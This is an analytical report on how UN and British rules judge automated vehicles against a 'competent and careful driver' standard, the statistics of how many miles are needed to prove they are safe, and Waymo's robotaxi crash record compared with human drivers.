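The rules that the United Nations approved in June 2026 and the principles that the British government drafted the same month both use the competent and careful driver as their standard, but unlike UN Regulation No. 157, neither defines that driver with formulas. A maker has to argue that its vehicle meets the standard, and officials decide whether the argument is good enough.

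### One standard in two UN regulations

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, approved two texts on automated driving systems (ADSs) on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, such as the European Union and Japan. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has the same technical requirements but is only a template. Each country, including the United States and China, decides whether and how to write it into domestic law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

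A country that votes for the template takes on a weak obligation. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), it should start the process of adopting some or all of the template, and if it finds it cannot, it tells the forum why. The United States voted in favour but had no federal safety rule for ADSs as of May 2026, so a robotaxi company in Phoenix did not have to convince a federal official that its vehicles matched a careful driver.

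Regulation 185 is not yet in force either. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the text on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a start date only about a month after the vote, which is too early for this regulation under the treaty procedure.

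*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's Department for Transport, quotes the central requirement that, as a "general concept", an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also be free from unreasonable risk, which is arguably a separate test. Suppose a robotaxi is as safe overall as a careful driver but often fails to notice people in wheelchairs, and its maker has a cheap fix but hasn't installed it. The robotaxi might meet the human standard, but the risk to wheelchair users would be hard to call reasonable.

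Negotiators are still deciding whom the system must be careful about. In May, Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, according to session reports in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The draft already listed animal behaviours among the things a system may encounter, and the experts agreed to discuss the definition further.

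### What an approval authority examines

Traditional vehicle approval relies heavily on pass-or-fail measurements, such as a laboratory test of a car's stopping distance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the new rules depend less on such tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after approval.

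For a company that wants approval for a city robotaxi, the process looks roughly like this:

1. The company defines the system's operational design domain (ODD). All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* notes that the system may be active only within those limits.
2. Auditors examine the company's safety management system, meaning the way it finds hazards, controls changes to its software and learns from incidents.
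3. The company tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and has to show that the tests are credible. It must document what each simulator covers and where it falls short. A simulator that models dry tarmac well but leaves out the spray from lorries cannot support a claim about driving in rain.
4. The company submits a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The authority reviews it and can check parts of it with its own track tests.
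5. Once the robotaxis are in service, they record safety data, and the company reports serious events to the authority.

One small part of a safety case shows what a reviewer has to do. Suppose the company claims that its robotaxi can stop for a pedestrian at night from 50 km/h. It argues that the vehicle travels 7 metres during the system's half-second reaction time and another 14 metres while braking at 7 m/s², so the system has to detect the pedestrian at least 21 metres away. As evidence, the company reports 200 track runs in which the system always detected a dummy at 60 metres.

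The arithmetic is correct, but a good reviewer would ask about the test conditions, including what the dummy was wearing. On a wet road with braking of only 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 31 metres, which still leaves a margin. If a parked van hides the pedestrian until the last 15 metres, there is no margin. Another 200 runs with the same dummy would not address this case, so the company needs a separate argument that the robotaxi slows down beside parked vans.

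A full safety case can contain thousands of such branches. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering consultancy, proposed giving regulators a shorter safety case report because the full cases "may be impractical to scrutinise". The proposal is realistic, but the maker would write the report and could easily leave out the weakest evidence.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which summarises the 80 responses to a 2025 British call for evidence, reports that some respondents objected to relying so heavily on safety cases supplied by makers. They compared this approach unfavourably with the licensing of human drivers and the regulation of medicines. Drug companies also run most of their own trials, which weakens the comparison with medicines, but they generally have to register a trial's design in advance, so it is harder for them to change the measure of success after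 seeing the results. An authority could similarly ask a carmaker to commit to its human benchmark before testing begins.

Reviewers also face gaps in the rules. A British paper from September, listed in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Japan raised a separate problem about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing what the car does. The maker of such a system may be able to show that the car stops for pedestrians but not explain why, which weakens the argument part of a safety case. A UN working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

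Monitoring after approval can correct some mistakes, but regulators would rather not wait for crashes. In October the European Commission presented research on warning signs, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the American recordings of volunteer drivers. The distance to the vehicle in front ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. That is a good result, but crashes are so rare that most alarms based on this measure would still be false.

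### A reference driver or a list of behaviours

In May, Britain proposed guidance on what "competent and careful" means in the UN rules. The revised July text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves most of the definition to the manufacturer. The manufacturer should explain how it defines the driver and allow for national differences. It can use a reference driver, like the simulated ones in Regulation 157, a list of behaviours expected of a careful driver, or both, with no presumption that either approach is better.

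The choice affects which faults are found. Suppose two companies want to show that their cars overtake cyclists safely. One simulates an attentive driver and shows that its car avoids every collision that this driver would avoid. The other shows that its car leaves at least 1.5 metres when overtaking and waits if there isn't room. The first car might still frighten many cyclists by passing them with 60 centimetres to spare, even if it never hits one. The second might always keep its distance when overtaking but react too slowly when a cyclist falls into the road.

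A thorough safety case would use both methods, but an authority may find it hard to insist on both if either one is acceptable under the guidance. A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would clarify that the guidance's examples are not compulsory and that authorities should assess each safety case on its own merits.

Authorities may also define the human driver differently. The Department for Transport reports that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering a definition of a competent and careful driver for automated lane keeping. This driver would be as proficient as someone who qualifies for the examiner training programme at CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. The assessment would compare the system's driving with that standard in several categories.

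The Dutch definition has the great advantage of referring to real drivers. A laboratory could measure how much room fifty of them leave and how early they slow down for a junction. It would learn less about how they handle emergencies, which are rare, or how they drive when tired and unobserved. These drivers are presumably also much better than most drivers a court would consider careful. If another country took the same words to mean an ordinary sober driver, its standard would be lower, and the Netherlands would normally have to accept vehicles approved under it.

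The guidance is still a draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the responsible UN working party sent it in September to WP.29's session of 16 to 20 November as an informal document, and it could be adopted in March 2027. If that timetable holds, Regulation 185 will take effect about two months before its guidance does.

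### Average, careful or faultless

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to pass a "self-driving test" before it can drive itself on public roads without a person monitoring it. The maker must have designed it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. The transport secretary must pay particular attention to a statement of safety principles when judging whether it is safe.

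The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, had asked the public whether a self-driving vehicle should have to be safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault.

The average driver is the easiest of the three to measure, because crash statistics already include everyone. The main objection to this standard is that "everyone" includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have 100 crashes in 100 million miles, and that these drivers cover 5 million of those miles and have 40 of the crashes. The other drivers then have 60 crashes in 95 million miles, or about 63 per 100 million. A robotaxi with 80 crashes per 100 million miles is better than average, but a sober, rested and attentive driver who switched to it would, on average,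 face a higher risk of a crash.

The careful-driver standard avoids this problem and is already familiar in British law, where a person commits careless driving by falling below what would be expected of "a competent and careful driver". But courts apply the phrase to one incident at a time, after hearing what happened, and have never had to derive a crash rate from it. People in the government's public workshops also found it somewhat ambiguous.

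The faultless-driver standard is the strictest when applied to a large fleet. Someone who drives 7,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 350,000 miles and might well never cause a crash. A thousand robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year cover about 143 times that distance annually. If officials applied the standard literally, one at-fault crash a year would break it, even though few groups of human drivers could do as well.

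In another way, the faultless-driver standard is too lenient. If a robotaxi with a green light hit a cyclist who had ridden through a red light, its maker could argue that the cyclist was at fault, even though a careful driver would have braked on seeing the cyclist approach.

All respondents agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and the commission for England and Wales has a section on the view that all three standards were too low. The Commissions left the decision to ministers. The government later proposed using the competent and careful driver as the standard, which 56 per cent of respondents supported and 39 per cent opposed.

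The Act requires principles that aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. It also aims for road safety in Great Britain to be better with these vehicles than without them. The draft principles of June 2026 set the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver, the minimum the Act allows.

One of several reasons the Department for Transport gives for not setting a higher standard is that nobody has defined one. This is a weak argument, since the department also admits that the responses produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. Its better argument is that a British standard above the UN one would impose extra requirements on manufacturers and delay vehicles that might prevent crashes. Whether the delay would lead to more deaths depends on how safe the vehicles turn out to be, which is what the standard is supposed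 to determine.

### The ten draft principles

The draft principles describe behaviour, and they fall into three rough groups:

- Principles 1 to 5 cover driving itself. The vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably.
- Principles 6 to 8 cover other people. The vehicle should improve road safety for all, interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk in a collision, and respond safely to the emergency services.
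- Principles 9 and 10 cover the limits of the machine. The vehicle should drive itself only within the limits it was designed for, and its design should suit the territory where it operates.

Principle 6 goes beyond total harm and calls for vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A fleet that halved injuries overall but doubled them among motorcyclists would satisfy the French railway rule, which allows one risk to rise if others fall by enough. It would probably fail principle 6, although the draft does not specify how large an increase is disproportionate.

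Under Principle 10, makers who compare a vehicle with human drivers should use data that comes from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represents British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Ordinary crash statistics don't separate those drivers from the rest, so a maker would have to estimate how many crashes to remove from the human total. A small change in that estimate could decide whether its vehicle met the standard.

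The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its decision by early December.

A robotaxi company may need consent to run passenger services in London as well as national authorisation. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, discusses criteria for that consent, including road danger, congestion and accessibility. A vehicle that drives as well as a careful person could therefore still face objections over congestion or accessibility.

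### Why Britain set no numerical target

Some people suggested a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance equal to that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this mainly because the transport secretary must judge a vehicle before it is in wide use. British trials are too small and too local to show statistically whether a vehicle has met such a target, and crash data can be collected only after crashes have happened.

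Any number must also be compared with a rate for human drivers, which varies with the type of road. The department adds that some police forces have had problems recording collisions. These problems should barely affect the national trend, but they make local comparisons unreliable, such as those needed to assess a robotaxi service that covers one city.

These are good reasons not to require a numerical standard before authorisation, but they are weaker afterwards, when a fleet may have driven many millions of miles. The Act requires the transport secretary to report every year on how self-driving vehicles are performing, and some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence suggested comparing them with human drivers at that stage. The government could announce in advance what crash rate would count as failure. Otherwise, a minister who has authorised a fleet will also decide whether its results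 are bad enough to act on, with no threshold set beforehand.

The department itself uses crash rates to argue that the technology is promising, citing Waymo's American record as evidence that current robotaxis do better than the average driver.

Behaviours have the practical advantage that officials can test them before a vehicle goes into service. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle approval authority have already adapted driving examiners' framework, initially to judge commercial pilot schemes. Investigators could later use the same behaviours to decide whether a vehicle drove acceptably before a crash.

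### From good behaviour to a safe fleet

The department reasons that if each self-driving vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers, and road safety will improve. The average for human drivers includes the drunk and the distracted, so replacing average drivers with careful ones should prevent crashes.

The weak point is that officials must infer from tests how a vehicle would behave in situations nobody thought to test. A learner in Britain can earn a licence after about 40 minutes on the road with an examiner. A test this short can work because the learner has human eyesight and has known for years what children and dogs tend to do. Software could drive faultlessly for 40 minutes and still fail to recognise a lorry lying on its side. Makers will provide far more evidence than a learner does, but officials will still have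 to make this inference.

Software faults can also affect a whole fleet. If one person habitually misjudges the speed of motorcycles, other drivers don't acquire the habit, but ten thousand robotaxis with the same software would all have it until the company noticed and corrected it. A behavioural assessment of one vehicle could therefore miss a fault that matters a great deal across the fleet.

Even perfect inference about driving would not guarantee the Act's second aim, because injuries can rise if safer vehicles drive more miles. Suppose people in a town have one injury crash per million miles, and robotaxis have 0.6. Residents drive 10 million fewer miles a year, which removes 10 crashes. But the robotaxis drive 25 million miles, because some passengers used to take the bus and the vehicles run empty between fares. They have 15 crashes, so the town has five more a year than before.

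The figures are invented, and robotaxis might instead mainly replace the journeys of tired people coming home at night. Tests of a vehicle's behaviour cannot show which will happen, but the annual report could if it covered the total distance travelled and what passengers would otherwise have done.

The department also notes that human error contributed to 88 per cent of recorded collisions in 2020. Self-driving vehicles might prevent a smaller share than that, because software also makes errors, and the department accepts that the vehicles may bring new risks.

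### Careful driving in all conditions

Respondents to the 2025 call for evidence said that driving safely in "all environmental conditions" was a key mark of careful and competent driving. Principle 9 allows a vehicle to drive itself only within its design limits. A robotaxi that cannot handle fog therefore falls short of the respondents' description, but it complies with the principle if it stays off the road in fog.

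One way to reconcile them is to judge the vehicle only on the journeys it makes, since careful drivers also sometimes stay at home in freezing fog. But once a journey has begun, a competent driver who runs into a patch of fog can usually slow down and continue, while a vehicle that has reached its limit has to stop or hand over control. Principle 4 requires the vehicle to adapt to the weather, but the maker decides in which conditions it stops instead.

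The British and UN standards therefore cover how well a vehicle drives within its ODD and do not specify how large the ODD must be. Neither standard requires full automation, so a Level 4 vehicle can meet the legal standard of a careful human driver even if it cannot make many of the journeys that driver makes every winter.

The comparison under principle 10 is fair because it is made in similar conditions, but it leaves out some of the harm that a vehicle's operating limits can cause. A vehicle that stops beside a motorway when fog arrives puts its passengers at risk. If a privately owned car drives itself on every clear day, its owner drives only in bad weather, and with less practice than before.

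The draft principles also exclude the handover to a "user-in-charge", the British term for a person in the vehicle who can take over the driving. The Department for Transport intends to cover this handover elsewhere in the regulatory framework. A car's driving in clear weather could therefore meet the draft's standard, while a handover prompted by fog would come under rules that the government is still developing.

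## How much driving would prove human-level safety

A company could try to prove that its cars are as safe as human drivers simply by driving them until it had enough data. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research organisation, calculated how far the cars would have to drive.

Kalra and Paddock's human benchmark is the American death rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. They chose this rate, which covers all roads, all weather and every kind of motor vehicle, because they were assessing full automation. For a Level 4 car, they would have needed the human death rate within the car's operational design domain (ODD).

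### Miles without a death

If a fleet's death rate is R per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−nR) when R is tiny. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than R, the company needs a record so good that a fleet with a rate of R would match it by luck only 5 per cent of the time. For a general confidence level C, that means e^(−nR) = 1 − C, so:

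n = −ln(1 − C) / R

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, the fleet has to drive without a death over a distance in which human drivers would average about three (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3). Human drivers average 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so that distance is about 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover this distance. Kalra and Paddock considered that much driving impractical before a launch, although Waymo's robotaxis have since driven about as far with nobody at the wheel.

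A fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 22 per cent chance of having none. Even a fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would fail about a quarter of the time. After one death, the company would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim of human-level safety.

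### Showing that the machine is better

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for two harder tasks, measuring a fleet's death rate precisely and showing that it is lower than the human rate. They repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes:

| What the company has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if the fleet has none at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
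| The fleet's own rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below people's, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last row are so large because a small difference is hard to distinguish from chance. Over 275 million miles, people would average 3 deaths and a fleet that is 20 per cent safer would average 2.4, a gap too small to detect. Over 11 billion miles, the averages are about 124 and 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so a gap of 25 is usually detectable. The company would still have a one-in-five chance of failing to detect the improvement. If it accepted a one-in-two chance, 5 billion miles would be enough.

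Smaller improvements are much harder to show. Showing that a fleet is 5 per cent safer would take 215 billion miles of driving, or nearly 10,000 years for a hundred cars. The human benchmark would also change during such a test, since the American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### One condition at a time

A fleet's average death rate doesn't show that it matches human drivers in every condition, because the fleet can be much safer than they are overall and still be much more dangerous in snow.

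Suppose that 1 per cent of driving is in snow, where the death rate with human drivers is twice its usual level. Over 10 billion miles, human driving would lead to 109 deaths, about 2 of them in snow. Now suppose that an automated fleet has ten times the human death rate in snow but half the human rate in all other conditions. Over the same distance, it would have about 22 deaths in snow and 53 in other conditions, or 75 in total. That is 31 per cent fewer deaths than with human drivers, but anyone travelling in snow would be far safer with a human driver.

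The 275-million-mile test would probably not reveal how dangerous this fleet is in snow. Only 2.75 million of those miles would be in snow, and the fleet would have a 55 per cent chance of driving them without a death.

To prove that a fleet is as safe as human drivers in snow, the company has to apply the formula to snow driving alone. The human rate in snow is 2.18 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet has to drive about 137 million miles in snow without a death. If it drives in snow only as often as people do, it has to drive 13.7 billion miles in total.

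Dividing 275 million miles by any other condition's share of human deaths gives the mileage needed for that condition. Snow accounts for 2 per cent of the deaths in this example, so it needs 13.7 billion miles. A condition with 0.1 per cent of the deaths needs 275 billion.

Suppose we divide all driving into 50 conditions, each with 2 per cent of human drivers' deaths. The fleet can collect evidence on all 50 at once, so 13.7 billion miles without a death would be enough to show human-level safety in every condition. Human drivers would have about 150 deaths over that distance. A fleet ten times as safe would average 15, and its chance of having none is about one in three million. A realistic test would therefore have to allow some deaths in each condition, which would require even more miles.

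The number 50 is also arbitrary. Snow at night differs from snow by day, and a snowy hill with worn lane markings differs from both. A critic can always name a rarer combination, however finely the company divides the conditions. Eventually the combinations become too rare to give a reliable human death rate for comparison. A combination that accounts for one in 10,000 American road deaths, for example, kills only about three people a year.

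A company can speed up the test by sending its cars to look for snow, but a hundred cars driving through it day and night at 25 mph would still need more than six years. If the company instead excludes snow from the ODD, it no longer has to prove anything about driving in snow. This is a good reason for a company to claim high automation even if it thinks its cars could do more.

### The older result for software

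Software engineers faced this problem long before companies sold rides in driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is similar to the requirements for aircraft. Such a system fails about once every 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

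Cars are an easier case. At 25 mph, human driving results in about one death every 3.7 million hours, which is about 2,700 times as often as that system fails. A large fleet can collect useful evidence about this rate, at least for driving in general, but evidence about rare conditions would again require impractical distances.

Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which use the bugs already found and fixed to predict how often the software will fail next. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once testers had removed 23 bugs, but the last one would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

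Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), asked what a perfect record implies about the future. For someone with no prior opinion of the software, they derived this formula:

chance of lasting another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the time the software has already run without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50 per cent. Much greater assurance requires longer testing or good reasons to trust the software before testing begins.

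### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so they provide evidence much sooner. Bishop (2016) suggested in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND study, that a hundred cars could show a crash rate as low as human drivers' by driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal when the car has no driver.

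This makes even the snow test look feasible. If people also crash twice as often in snow, a fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles in snow without a reported crash. That would take about 79 million miles of driving in total if snow made up its usual share.

The method assumes that a machine's crashes are as likely to be fatal as a human driver's. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. An automated fleet might halve the number of crashes, mostly by avoiding bumps in car parks, but fail to see some pedestrians on fast roads at night. If its crashes were three times as likely to be fatal, deaths would rise by 50 per cent.

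Differences in reporting also affect the comparison. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60 per cent of crashes go unreported, whereas a test fleet may record every scrape. Counting only injuries or more serious crashes reduces this mismatch but requires more miles.

### Starting with some confidence

RAND's formula leaves out everything the company knew before the road test. Bayesian methods start with a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in, but the starting belief can determine the result when there are few or no deaths to count.

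Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, addressed this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what he or she can defend, and the method fills in the rest with the least favourable assumptions. One of their examples works like this:

1. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the cars are at least 100 times as safe as people, perhaps because engineers have thoroughly checked a simple backup system that can stop the car.
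2. The method assumes that the cars are otherwise just worse than people. The starting odds are therefore 9 to 1 in the cars' favour.
3. The fleet drives 69 million miles without a death. Cars 100 times as safe as people would manage this 99 per cent of the time, and cars about as dangerous as people 47 per cent of the time.
4. The odds rise to 9 × 0.99 / 0.47, or about 19 to 1, which is 95 per cent confidence that the cars are at least as safe as people.

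That is a quarter of RAND's distance. An assessor who began with only 10 per cent confidence would need 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure. The method also requires much more driving once people have died. After 43 deaths, even an assessor who began with 90 per cent confidence would need 79 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20 per cent below the human one, compared with about 5 billion under RAND's approach.

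Most of the reduction in required driving therefore comes from the belief in step 1, which is a strong belief to hold about a car before its road test. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming extremely low accident probabilities are often wrong. A regulator should ask how often similar confidence in similar systems has been justified.

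Poor records can also undermine the method. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that checks a car's planned moves and either allows them or intervenes. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that if the log records four failures without their type, an assessor who tries to be cautious about the missing details can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

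### What an update does to past miles

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same. A new software version may have a different death rate, and a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Under the strictest reading, each update resets the mileage count to zero, so if a company updates its cars every two months, they would have to drive 275 million miles between updates.

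Discarding all the evidence from the old version seems excessive after a small change. In the 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new version would need if the old one had driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no more miles. One who is 99 per cent sure needs 19 million more, and one who is 80 per cent sure needs 170 million more.

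The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed because the calculation starts from a weaker belief about the new version. The assessor began with 90 per cent confidence in the old version itself, but assumes only that the new one is probably no worse than its predecessor.

The same arithmetic applies when the cars move to a new city or season. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven through a winter and is about to drive in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In this case, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

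Even this modest saving depends on moving from harder conditions to easier ones. A company expanding from Phoenix to Minneapolis cannot plausibly assume that the new conditions are no worse. Progress towards full automation mostly means moving into harder conditions, where earlier miles help least.

### Choosing the difficult situations

Most miles are uneventful, so developers also test cars in situations they expect to be difficult, on a track or in simulation. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show that whether this testing finds more faults than ordinary driving depends on where the faults are.

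A developer with 1,000 tests to run could choose situations at random from ordinary driving, or divide driving into 100 types of situation and test each type ten times. If a fault appears only in dense fog, where it makes the car fail one time in five, and dense fog makes up one in 1,000 ordinary situations, the random tests have an 18 per cent chance of finding the fault, while ten tests in fog have an 89 per cent chance. If another fault makes the car fail in one of every 100 motorway merges, and merges make up 30 per cent of ordinary situations, the random tests have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, while ten merge tests have only a 10 per cent chance.

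Finding faults also doesn't measure how safe the car is. To get an overall failure rate from the tests, the developer has to multiply the failure rate in each type of situation by how often that type occurs on the road, then add up the results. This assumes that the list of situations is complete and the frequencies are right. Zhao and colleagues also point out that developers have no agreed rule for when to stop testing. Even after covering every item on a list, a developer doesn't know how much risk remains.

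Accelerated testing makes conditions harsher than normal so that failures appear sooner. It works well for bridges, because a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software usually lacks this continuity. A car that copes with a blizzard may still fail in drizzle if the wet road reflects the traffic lights.

Simulators can produce billions of miles cheaply, but those miles count as evidence about real driving only if the simulator behaves like the road. The 2025 study gives an example with invented figures, comparing 500 real situations, 17 of them near misses, with 2,000 simulated ones, 45 of them near misses. The near-miss rates are 3.4 per cent on the road and 2.25 per cent in simulation, too far apart to meet the study's standard for a match. More runs would reduce the effect of chance on the simulated rate, but would not correct a simulator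 that makes the road too easy. After the developer improves the simulator, its near-miss rate rises to 2.9 per cent, which meets the standard.

The developer then runs 50,000 simulations and estimates a near-miss rate between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent. That range is misleadingly precise because it applies only to the simulator, while the 500 real situations are consistent with anything from about 1.8 to 5 per cent. The problem is worse for deaths, because a small road sample will normally contain none to compare with the simulation.

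In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after two decades and accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the main doubt was now whether the test set-up could be trusted, including how it decided which results were correct. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

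### Deploying before the proof is complete

If proof requires billions of miles, waiting for it may cause deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares early and late launches in 500 possible futures. An early launch saved more lives over the long term in all 500 and over the short term in most.

In one modelled scenario, Americans can buy automated cars from 2020, when the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040, spread faster and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Because the modelled cars improve with experience, a delay postpones some of that improvement as well as the benefits.

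The difficulty is knowing whether the cars are 10 per cent safer at launch. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing this from deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes how only large-scale deployment can remove the uncertainty, but the uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify.

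The results also depend on assumptions about how quickly the cars improve and how many people buy them. If developers could learn nearly as fast from simulation and small test fleets, waiting would do less harm. A bad crash could also turn the public against the technology. Kalra therefore thought the right time to launch was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, when RAND published the work. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

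The argument for early deployment is much stronger for a small fleet than for a whole country. If automated cars were 20 per cent more dangerous than human drivers without anyone knowing, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would cause about one extra death every five years. Replacing all American driving with these cars would cause about 6,500 extra deaths a year. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, ask how policymakers should weigh small risks now against larger gains later.

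Salako and Muhammad describe a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company expands its fleet in stages and at each stage makes a claim only about the near future. Short steps help because, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven 50 million miles without a death has an even chance of driving another 50 million without one, but a 91 per cent chance of driving another 5 million. The regulator can approve the 5 million, then review the results before deciding whether to approve more.

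The stages have to cover driving conditions as well as distance. A fleet could expand from 50 million miles to 500 million in Arizona's deserts without driving in snow, so it would still need to start with a few cars in its first Minneapolis winter.

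## Waymo's crash record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is the largest test so far of whether an automated driver is as safe as a human one. Waymo compares the robotaxis' crashes with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered Waymo's latest figures in September. The robotaxis had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that killed or seriously injured someone.

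Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its robotaxis are safer than the average human driver on the city streets they use, within their operational design domain (ODD). It is weaker evidence about how they compare with careful drivers, and it is too short to show whether they cause fewer deaths.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, people | Difference | Serious crashes expected from people | Serious crashes, Waymo |
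|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 10 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 2 | 0 |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 58 | 3 |

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo publishes rates for serious crashes, which have to be multiplied by the mileage to get the counts in the last two columns. Human drivers would have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or about 57 over 271.3 million miles. The more exact figures of 55 fewer crashes and a 94.8 per cent reduction imply 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones.

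Three is a small number, so luck could have affected it. Waymo's 95 per cent confidence intervals allow for this with an exact Poisson method, which finds the range of long-run averages that could plausibly produce a count of three. The robotaxis would have three or fewer serious crashes only 2.5 per cent of the time if their true average over this distance were 8.8, and three or more only 2.5 per cent of the time if it were 0.6. Dividing these two averages by 58 gives a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent. The human rate adds almost no uncertainty of this kind because it comes from billions of miles of driving.

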